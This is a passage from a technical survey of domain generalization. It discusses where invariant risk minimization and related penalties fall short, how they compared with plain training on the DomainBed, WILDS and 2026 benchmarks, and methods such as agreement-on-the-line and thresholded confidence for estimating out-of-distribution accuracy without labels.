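The two equations have four solutions. One is zero, and another is $a = b = 0.8$, the predictor that ignores colour. The other two, $(0.96, 0.29)$ and $(0.29, 0.96)$, both use colour. Neither equation contains $\beta$, so these solutions pass the test in every domain of this kind, and adding training domains can't exclude them. IRMv1 picks the solution with the lowest training loss, which is $(0.96, 0.29)$.

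| Predictor | Loss, $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss in the test domain, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier allowed | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does. Its solution also isn't invariant in the original sense, because the average label for a given output differs between domains. When the model outputs 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one training domain, 0.50 in the other and 0.98 in the test domain.

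The failure here affects confidence but not accuracy. All three trained predictors follow the shape when the bits disagree, so all are right 90% of the time in every domain. The failure was also milder in networks trained on images with these probabilities, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. It became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, as in the two-bit model.

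With finite data, sampling error makes every correlation differ slightly between domains, so there may be no useful predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint when the penalty is unlimited. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three training domains by at most 0.005, the solution to the strict version of IRMv1 changed from a good invariant predictor to the one that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty weight $\lambda$ can avoid this, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

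Even a perfect search for invariance can end with the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between domains. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM chooses the second, which is worse than the first in any domain where $\theta$ is positive.

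### Later objectives and the conditions they add

One response, V-REx (Krueger et al., 2020), replaces IRM's gradient penalty with a penalty on the variance of the risks across training domains. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe it as more stable in practice than the gradient penalty. But V-REx assumes that a good predictor has about the same risk in every domain, and the three-variable example violates this assumption. The correct rule, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, has errors of 10 and 20 in the two domains, whereas the pooled rule has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. V-REx would therefore penalize the correct rule far more than the pooled rule.

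Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, traced the two-bit failure to the form of the IRMv1 condition. For squared loss, it requires $\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] = \mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]$ in each domain. Both sides can change across domains, so the condition doesn't hold anything constant. Their alternative, MRI, requires the average output for a given label to be the same in every domain. Its practical version requires only that $\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$ be the same.

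In the two-bit problem, this condition immediately gives $a = b$, so the predictor has to ignore colour. On a version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise, MRI reached 86% test accuracy and IRMv1 reached 52% when both used the standard penalty. With a better optimization method, MRI reached 90% and IRMv1 91%, although MRI still had the lower test loss (0.29 against 0.47).

MRI requires the distributions of the labels and of the invariant features to be the same in every domain. The three-variable example violates this condition too, since $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so MRI would reject the correct rule. Huh and Baidya's guarantee for linear problems still requires more training domains than spurious features. On two collections of real photographs, neither MRI nor IRMv1 improved significantly on ERM.

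Different penalties also remove spurious features in different ways as their strength grows. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analysed this with tools from the physics of phase transitions. In their simplest model, a feature's coefficient is the product of two trained weights. It settles at a size of

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\,\big)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}$$

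where $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ how much it varies between domains, $\mu$ is the weight decay and $m$ the curvature of the loss. The numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ are the strengths of two kinds of penalty, one quadratic in the weights and the other quartic.

With $a = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $m = \gamma = 1$, the coefficient is 0.4 without a penalty. A quadratic penalty removes the feature completely at $\lambda_2 = 2.4$. A quartic penalty of strength 10 still leaves a coefficient of 0.04, and no finite strength brings it to zero. V-REx behaves mainly like the quartic penalty. IRM does too at first, but its higher-order terms can make the coefficient rise and fall as $\lambda$ grows, with sharp drops at large $\lambda$. Experiments on small networks showed the same patterns, which may help explain why IRM is hard to tune.

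Ideally, a penalty is strong enough to remove spurious features but weak enough to leave the stable ones intact. Wang and colleagues find that a range of such strengths exists when the stable feature predicts well relative to how much it varies between domains. But penalizing the right features requires knowing how each varies across domains in general, which can't be learned from a finite number of training domains without further assumptions. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that accuracy on the new domain peaked at a moderate penalty and collapsed at a strong one, which removed information about the labels as well as the domains.

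### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) identify two necessary conditions for a network to be optimal in every domain, including new ones. The network must be optimal in each training domain, and its features must retain all the information that the input contains about the invariant features. The network's features may also contain other information.

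For methods like IRM, whether these requirements give a guarantee depends on the training data. If the training domains together contain every combination of causal and spurious features, a predictor that is optimal in all of them is optimal everywhere. This condition does not involve a penalty, which agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' point that ERM should also do well when the domains cover the possibilities.

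Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods fail because they are designed to meet conditions that can't be verified with a few domains, and violate the necessary ones in the process. Their example is the information bottleneck, an addition to IRM that removes as much information from the features as possible without raising the training error. If background is enough to predict the training labels, the bottleneck may discard shape. When they increased its weight from 1 to 100 on PACS, accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

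Their analysis assumes that the invariant features contain everything the image reveals about the label. Colored MNIST violates this assumption by design. A quarter of the labels are flipped before the colours are assigned, so colour carries information about the label that shape does not, and a network must use colour to reach the lowest training error. Arjovsky and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction. They expected ERM to do well when people label images by looking at them, because the relation between image and label is then often stable. They expected invariance to help more when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. Most image benchmarks use labels that people assigned by looking at the images.

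Finding the invariant features can also be computationally hard. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in two domains, even in a linear problem where all the correlations are known exactly. This means no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains NP-hard even when the data determine the right answer, but Gu and colleagues give an efficient method for data with additional structure.

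### When an unstable feature is worth using

IRM aims for the lowest risk in the worst possible domain, but a user may face much milder changes, under which a spurious feature can still improve predictions. In Gu and colleagues' version of the cow example, the background helps as long as more than half the cows in the new domain stand on grass. Their method adds a penalty to pooled regression that is larger for variables that make predictions vary more between domains. Strengthening this penalty gradually moves the solution from the most accurate pooled predictor to the causal one.

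Ignoring unstable features is especially costly when some causes of the outcome are missing from the data. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use the model

$$Y = C + U + \varepsilon, \qquad X = U - C + \eta$$

where the causes $C$ and $U$ and the noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent with variance 1. Nobody observes $U$, but $X$ contains information about it. A predictor that uses only the observed cause $C$ has a mean squared error of 2. Adding $X$ gives the predictor $1.5\,C + 0.5\,X$, with an error of 1.5.

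Which predictor is better in a new domain depends on what has changed. If the mean of $U$ rises by 2, the error of the causal predictor rises from 2 to 6, while that of the predictor with $X$ rises only to 2.5, because $X$ reflects part of the change. This shift changes the relation between $Y$ and its observed cause, even though the mechanism that produces $Y$ stays the same. If instead $X$ acquires extra noise with variance 4, the causal predictor keeps its error of 2, and the error of the predictor with $X$ is again 2.5.

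The two shifts affect the unlabelled data differently, since extra noise raises the variance of $X$ and a change in the mean of $U$ does not. Zuo and Wang's method learns from the training domains which changes in the unlabelled data indicate that a variable has become unreliable, and then chooses the variables for each new domain accordingly. It predicted better than fixed choices of variables, including causal and invariant ones, in simulations and two applications, although the gain was small in the application that predicted income from census data. The method can't work when two shifts affect the unlabelled data in the same way but require different variables.

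*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) relaxes the invariance requirement in another way, for cases where the mechanism that produces the label changes. It looks for parts of the relation that remain stable and lets the rest vary.

Strict invariance can still be useful when the candidate variables are known. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) predicted end-stage kidney disease from health records, and its invariant models gave the best predictions in environments absent from the training data, even when part of the training data was corrupted. These models select from recorded measurements, whereas an image network must first learn its features from pixels.

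## Invariance methods against plain training on DomainBed and WILDS

The theory of invariance gives conditions under which a penalty should beat ERM, but not how often real data meet them. Experiments published before 2020 gave little guidance because each new method was tested with its own datasets, network and tuning procedure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a testbed that keeps these the same for every method.

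### The DomainBed comparison

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic, and the other five consist of real images: PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, DomainNet and Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in several visual styles. For each dataset, the testbed holds out each domain in turn, trains on the rest, and averages the accuracies on the held-out domains.

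The first version, from July 2020, compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM. Several of the others try to make the features look alike in every domain. CORAL, for example, penalizes differences in the features' means and covariances. If $\mu_d$ and $C_d$ are the mean and covariance in domain $d$, it adds to the training loss a multiple of

$$\sum_{d<e}\Big(\lVert \mu_d - \mu_e\rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_e\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

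where the last term sums the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. CORAL ignores the labels when it compares domains, whereas IRM asks whether the same classifier is optimal in each. Another alternative, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), gives more weight to the training domains with the highest loss.

Each method got 20 random hyperparameter settings for every held-out domain, and the whole study ran three times with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks. A second version, published in 2021, covered fourteen methods and 58,000 networks.

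Both versions compared three rules for model selection. Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn and trains on the rest, picks the hyperparameters that do best on the omitted domains, and then retrains on all the training domains. Test-domain validation uses labelled examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this rule an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, because a real user would not have those examples.

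| Version | Selection rule | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| 2020 | Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| 2020 | Test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 (MMD) |
| 2021 | Training domains | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.5 (CORAL) |
| 2021 | Leave one domain out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 (CORAL) |
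| 2021 | Test domain | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 69.2 (CORAL) |

MMD is another method that matches feature distributions. In the first version, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat this claim for the second version, but their table shows CORAL 1.8 points ahead of ERM with leave-one-domain-out validation.

A single dataset can also strongly affect a method's average. In the 2020 results with training-domain validation, IRM's average was one point below ERM's, mostly because of DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 71.1% and ERM 71.3%. MMD's average fell from 66.8% in the first version to 63.3% in the second, mainly because its accuracy on DomainNet fell sharply. This drop was larger than the difference between most methods and ERM.

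A few differences were more consistent. For example, CORAL beat ERM on Office-Home by 1.1 to 2.8 points under all three rules in both versions. CORAL may well help on some datasets, though the gain is small.

The design of the comparison partly explains the near-ties. Many of the methods add a penalty to the ordinary loss, and they behave like ERM when the penalty is weak enough. If a strong penalty hurts performance, the hyperparameter search will tend to pick a weak one, and the method will score about as well as ERM even though its penalty contributes nothing.

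### Why plain training did so well

ERM did better than most published results for specialized methods. In the 2020 version of "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", it reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result listed, and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with 65.5%. By the paper's second version, RSC had a published result of 87.8% on PACS. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC in DomainBed, it reached 85.2%, slightly below ERM's 85.5%.

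Part of ERM's strength came from a larger network. Some earlier studies had used ResNet-18, while DomainBed used ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet. In the 2021 version, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy on the five real datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%, a gain about four times CORAL's lead over ERM on the same datasets. Data augmentation added less than a point on average, but almost five points on Terra Incognita.

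Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet is the main influence on its accuracy in new domains, as accuracy on the line would suggest. If so, when a new method is tested with a better network than the baseline, the gain from the network will look like a gain from the method.

### Model selection on Colored MNIST

IRM's one clear success in DomainBed depended on how the network was chosen. These are the average accuracies on Colored MNIST in the 2020 version.

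| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These figures are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, because they held out only the domain in which the colours are reversed, whereas DomainBed holds out each domain in turn. When the reversed domain is among the training domains, colour agrees with the label in only about half of the pooled examples, so it is little help in predicting the label, even for ERM.

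When the reversed domain is held out, training-domain validation almost always selects the wrong network. Colour predicts the validation labels better than shape does, so this method rejects a network that ignores colour even if the search finds one. Test-domain validation keeps that network because colour usually predicts the wrong label in the test domain.

Leaving one domain out doesn't solve the problem. When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour predicts the label in both remaining domains, so the rule still favours networks that rely on it. When the reversed domain is in the training set, each trial network learns from one domain and is validated on another where colour predicts the opposite label. The rule then probably favours networks that have learned very little, which would explain why both methods did worse.

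Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. This matters because an invariance method is supposed to give up some ID accuracy for OOD accuracy, and selecting hyperparameters by validation score on the training domains undoes this by favoring settings with high ID accuracy.

However, better model selection would not have been enough for IRM to match ERM on the other datasets. Even with test-domain validation in the 2020 version, ERM averaged about 1.8 points more than IRM on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST. IRM's overall average was higher, 69.2% against 68.9%, only because of Colored MNIST, which IRM's inventors had designed to demonstrate the method.

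*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that information about the test data can still leak into DomainBed results through the range of hyperparameters searched. It recommends testing each trained network on several new domains and starting from weights pretrained without labels.

### WILDS and the cost of real shifts

DomainBed's datasets are convenient but often artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who needs to classify cartoons would normally collect some labelled cartoons. WILDS, the 2021 benchmark by Koh and colleagues, takes its ten datasets from applications in which new domains arise naturally, and many of these datasets have far more domains than DomainBed's. For example, its camera-trap photographs come from 323 cameras and its code from 8,421 repositories.

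To measure how much a shift lowers accuracy, we have to separate its effect from the difficulty of the new data. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, where the training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to find there, and even a model trained on North American images would be less accurate. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture of old and new domains and tested both models on the same new images. The difference between the two scores is a fairer estimate of the shift's effect than the usual gap between ID and OOD accuracy.

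They could do this for four of the ten datasets. For the other six, the comparison score is measured on held-out data from the training domains or on a random split, or it is average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The table gives the comparison score for ERM and the OOD scores for ERM and three alternatives, all from 2021. Scores are percentages except for the poverty maps, where they are correlations.

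| Dataset and task | What the OOD score measures | ERM, comparison | ERM, OOD | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | New cameras (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, genetic changes in cells | New experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, activity of molecules | New molecular structures (average precision) | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
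| GlobalWheat, heads of wheat | New fields | 63.3 | 49.6 | – | – | – |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW, land use | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, household wealth | New countries, worse of urban and rural areas | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, review sentiment | New users, at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
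| Py150, code completion | New repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. On a slightly different version of the wheat test, group DRO scored 47.9% and ERM 51.2%.

On the datasets other than CivilComments, only CORAL scored higher than ERM, and only on the camera-trap dataset. IRM scored lower than ERM on all of these datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it, sometimes by a wide margin. The ranking of methods on Camelyon17 is weak evidence because scores there varied by six to eight points between training runs, but several of the differences on other datasets are much larger than the variation between runs.

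A method can lose less accuracy on new data and still be less accurate there. In code completion, IRM's accuracy fell 3.0 points, from 67.3% on familiar repositories to 64.3% on new ones, while ERM's fell 7.5. IRM is more robust by this measure, but ERM was more accurate on both kinds of repository, so a programmer with a new repository would be better off with ERM.

WILDS also handles model selection differently. Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters on validation domains separate from both the training and test domains. In their experiments this worked at least as well as validating on the training domains, whereas in DomainBed leaving domains out usually worked worse. The difference is likely due to WILDS having more domains. One group of unfamiliar cameras in WILDS is fairly similar to another, but in DomainBed accuracy on sketches is a poor guide to accuracy on photographs.

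### What the entry rule leaves out

WILDS includes only shifts that substantially lower accuracy, so its ten gaps can't be used to estimate how much a typical natural shift lowers it. The cases that Koh and colleagues examined but left out help give a fuller account of how natural shifts affect accuracy.

A model that recognizes which kinds of object appear in driving footage performed about as well when the weather, time of day or place changed. However, earlier studies found that these changes can hurt performance on other tasks with the same footage, such as locating and outlining objects. In product and restaurant reviews, several shifts, including changes in time and product category, caused only modest drops in performance.

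Another excluded dataset has large gaps in performance between groups that the shift doesn't cause. It records pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the task is to predict whether they had one. At a threshold where the model finds 60% of the weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, but only 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged did. If the cause were too little relevant training data, training only on stops of Black pedestrians should have raised the second figure, but it was 13.1%. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, which no method for handling shift could fix.

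Another dataset, on where proteins bind to DNA in different cell types, did show a gap. Koh and colleagues left it out partly because they could not train a model that did well on all cell types, even when the training data included every type.

The WILDS entry rule excludes shifts that barely reduce ERM's accuracy. This should favour robust methods, so their failure there is stronger evidence against them. But a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a spurious feature caused it. Images from new cameras can contain unfamiliar species, darkness or odd angles, and ignoring the background wouldn't help with any of these.

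### The 2026 re-evaluations

The DomainBed and WILDS results are five or six years old. Two large studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with newer methods and other kinds of data.

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, used phone motion sensors to tell apart activities such as walking, running and climbing stairs. They tested one shift to a different dataset, often with other people, phones and recording procedures, and another in which only the phone's position on the body changed. They trained four kinds of network with ERM and twelve alternatives, including CORAL, group DRO and V-REx, the relative of IRM that penalizes differences in risk between domains.

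None of the twelve methods significantly beat ERM under either shift, and several did significantly worse when the dataset changed. ERM++ came closest, at 0.8 points above ERM on new datasets, but the difference was not significant. ERM++ is itself plain training with a classifier warm-up, more careful fine-tuning and weight averaging.

Combinations of methods did better. ERM++ with a network that adapts its filters to each input reached 70.5% on new datasets, 2.9 points above plain ERM. On new phone positions, the best combination reached 52.5%, 4.9 points above plain ERM. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the test domains.

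The study also measured the accuracy lost through model selection. For the best combinations of three components, the checkpoints chosen on the training domains were on average 2.3 points better than ERM on new datasets and 2.0 points better on new positions. The checkpoints from the same runs that did best on the test set were 4.3 and 7.6 points better, so selection on the training domains recovered about 53% and 26% of the possible gain. The true loss is likely to be smaller, since the best of 100 checkpoints on a given test set owes its score partly to chance. Still, model selection is evidently a problem on real data as well as on Colored MNIST.

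In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight methods designed for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The eight methods did not include IRM or CORAL. The table shows average accuracy in new domains.

| Task | What changes | ERM | Best specialized method | Difference (points) |
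|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (EPIC-Kitchens, video and sound) | Kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% | 5.1 |
| Everyday actions (HAC, video and sound) | Humans, animals or cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% | 2.0 |
| Motor faults (HUST Motor) | Speed of the motor | 69.9% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Sentiment in video clips | Dataset, and sometimes language | 65.6% | 66.6% | 1.0 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That is fair for sentiment and HAC, where the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, but it understates the gains on the other two. On the kitchen data, seven of the eight methods beat ERM, so the gain is not just one method scoring well by chance.

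The study does show that the gains are hard to rely on. The best method on the kitchen data, MBCD, was slightly worse than ERM on motor faults. When Dong and colleagues replaced the video and sound networks with transformers and reran four of the specialized methods, the largest lead over ERM on the kitchen data shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7. A method's advantage in one row of the table therefore gives little reason to expect the same advantage elsewhere.

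### Explanations for the missing advantage

One possible explanation is that invariance is the wrong aim for most natural shifts. Penalties like IRM's can't test this well, because when they fail it is unclear whether they found the invariant features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, avoided this problem by using tabular data and picking the likely causes of the outcome by hand. In all 16 of their tasks, from areas such as health, employment and education, models that used every available variable were more accurate than models restricted to the likely causes, in both the original domain and the new one. The restricted models also lost no less accuracy between domains.

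This is strong evidence against a general rule that causal features generalize better across domains. It fits the earlier regression example, in which an unstable feature remained worth using until its noise had grown sixfold. It doesn't rule out that causal features sometimes help, because the recorded causes may be incomplete and all 16 shifts may have been too mild to make the other variables harmful.

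A second explanation is that invariance would help but the methods do not achieve it. Colored MNIST partly supports this, because IRM could produce a network that largely ignored colour, but the usual selection rule did not choose it. On real images, IRM trailed ERM even with selection on the test domain. The cause in DomainBed may be too few domains, since Rosenfeld and colleagues require more domains than spurious features. This explanation is weaker for WILDS, where IRM also failed on datasets whose domains were hundreds of cameras or thousands of repositories.

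The benchmarks may also be misspecified, so that they fail to reward invariance. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) found evidence consistent with this in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, which tested eight methods on medical images and on patient records over time. The methods gave no consistent gain over ERM on the real images, and only limited gains on the records, in scenarios where the researchers had added extreme spurious correlations. Invariance methods can thus help when spurious correlations are severe, but natural differences between hospitals did not seem to produce such correlations often.

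Pretraining is another possible explanation. If a network already has good features from millions of other images, a penalty applied during fine-tuning may have little left to improve. Dong and colleagues found that a large CLIP model, with no training on the task, recognized 91.1% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoons, while the best specialized method reached 71.0%. The same model recognized only 33.0% of the kitchen actions, far below ERM, presumably because web images seldom show such actions from the cook's point of view.

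Pretraining can't fully explain why invariance methods fail to beat ERM, because the twelve objectives in the motion-sensor study started from random weights and still failed to beat it. The most plausible account combines the other explanations, so that dropping unstable features lowers accuracy under most natural shifts, and where dropping them would raise accuracy, validation on the training domains tends to select models that keep them.

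### What has helped

The clearest success in WILDS came from using group labels. The goal in CivilComments is good accuracy on comments that mention each of several demographic groups, all of which appear in the training data. ERM classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall but only 56.0% in its worst group. Group DRO, which uses the labels to concentrate on the group with the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also improved on ERM there, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which showed the models more minority-group examples.

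In the subpopulation shift, group DRO could optimize almost exactly what the test measured. On new cameras, hospitals or molecules, performance on the worst training domain doesn't reliably predict performance on the next domain, and group DRO did worse than plain training (ERM).

Weight averaging has a better record when the starting point is a strong pretrained model, as the CLIP experiments with averaged weights showed. The evidence from motion sensors is weaker. ERM++ beat plain ERM in about 53% of its runs across all the settings Napoli and Borin tried, more often than any other objective, but it combines averaging with other changes, so averaging may not explain the gain.

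More varied training data helped most in the study by Dong and colleagues. With ERM, training on two kitchens instead of one raised accuracy in a new kitchen from 51.3% to 59.8%, a larger gain than any specialized method brought. Training on three motor speeds instead of one raised accuracy at a new speed from 42.6% to 69.9%. Adding domains also added examples, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The distinction matters little to a developer choosing between another source of data and another training method.

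## Estimating accuracy under shift without labels

The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can be used to predict how well a network will do on new data, but fitting it requires labelled OOD examples, which could be used to measure OOD accuracy directly. Deployers usually have only unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, such as scans from a new hospital that no doctor has read yet. Several methods try to estimate OOD accuracy from these inputs and labelled ID data.

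### Agreement on the line

Anyone can check whether two networks give the same answer for an image without knowing the correct label. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rates at which pairs of networks agree follow a line of their own. Write $\mathrm{agr}_D(f,g)$ for the share of examples from $D$ on which networks $f$ and $g$ agree. On shifts with a tight line for accuracy,

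$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{D'}(f,g)) \approx u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_D(f,g)) + v$$

and the slope $u$ and intercept $v$ are almost the same as for accuracy. On shifts where accuracies scatter, agreement rates scatter too. This suggests a way to estimate OOD accuracy:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on held-out ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
2. Convert these rates to the probit scale and fit a line.
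3. If the fit is close, apply its slope and intercept to each network's ID accuracy.

Suppose that three networks classify satellite images with ID accuracies of 72% (A), 78% (B) and 85% (C), and that each pair agrees at the following rate.

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | Probit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 63% | 0.524 and 0.332 |
| A and C | 75% | 68% | 0.674 and 0.468 |
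| B and C | 80% | 73% | 0.842 and 0.613 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.885 and an intercept of −0.131. Network C's ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.036, so its estimated OOD probit value is $0.885 \times 1.036 - 0.131 = 0.786$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 78.4%. The estimated OOD accuracies of A and B are 65.0% and 71.0%.

Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S. A refinement, ALine-D, also uses each pair's distance from the fitted line, and lowers a network's accuracy estimate if its pairs tend to fall below the line. With $n$ networks, the adjustment on the probit scale is $2/(n-2)$ times the sum of the network's deviations, so the method needs at least three networks. The networks can be checkpoints from a single training run. The average error was then 2.2 points on a replication of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

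### When the two lines coincide

The table compares the fitted lines for six of the shifts that Baek and colleagues tested.

| OOD test data | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Intercept: accuracy, agreement | $R^2$: accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, 0.870 | −0.228, −0.239 | 0.995, 0.996 |
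| FMoW, satellite images | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| iWildCam, camera traps | 0.700, 0.411 | −0.037, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |

Among the shifts with a close fit, the slopes differed significantly only on CIFAR-10.2. For a network with 95% ID accuracy on that shift, the accuracy line gives 83.6% OOD accuracy and the agreement line gives 87.6%. For a network with 75% ID accuracy on ImageNetV2, the accuracy line gives 62.9% and the agreement line gives 64.9%. On all the closely fitting shifts in the table, the agreement line is higher than the accuracy line above about 62% ID accuracy, so the estimates tend to be slightly too high.

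The match between the accuracy and agreement lines seems to be particular to neural networks. On CIFAR-10 with fog, older methods such as random forests fell on the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement lines had different slopes and intercepts. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) proved in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* that the two intercepts can differ for networks with random, fixed hidden weights. It is still unknown why the intercepts nearly coincide in fully trained networks.

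### Confidence thresholds

Other methods need only one network. A classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class. The simplest estimate of OOD accuracy is the average confidence on the new data, but networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples below it equals the ID error rate. The share of OOD examples below the same threshold is the estimated OOD error rate.

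For example, if a network misclassifies 200 of 1,000 ID examples, the threshold is set so that exactly 200 of those examples have confidence below it. If 340 of 1,000 OOD examples have confidence below that threshold, the estimated OOD accuracy is 66%. The 200 ID examples below the threshold need not be the ones the network misclassified, since only the totals have to match.

On natural shifts from ImageNet, a version of ATC that measures confidence by entropy estimated accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On satellite images, the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points. ATC did much worse when the new images of a class showed kinds of animal or object absent from training. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, though average confidence did even worse.

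Baek and colleagues compared ALine-D, which estimates accuracy from agreement between networks, with ATC, which uses confidence. ATC was more accurate on ImageNetV2, with an error of 1.1 points against 2.1 for ALine-D. ALine-D was more accurate for weak networks and on most of the other shifts. On Camelyon17, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a linear trend, ALine-D's error was 5.5 points and ATC's was 11.9.

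### Why no method can work on every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can't determine accuracy without an assumption about the shift. Even if we knew the ID distribution and the new inputs perfectly, we could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if that knowledge and the assumption together left just one possible rule linking the new inputs to their labels.

A medical example shows the difficulty. Suppose a classifier calls patients sick when a test is positive, which happens for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. At the first hospital, half the patients are sick, so 60% test positive and the classifier is 80% accurate. At a second hospital, 36% test positive.

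- Under covariate shift, a test result means the same at both hospitals. The classifier is right for 75% of positive results and 87.5% of negative ones, so its accuracy is 83%.
- Under label shift, the test behaves as before within each group, but fewer patients are sick. A positive rate of 36% then implies that 10% are sick, and accuracy is 72%.

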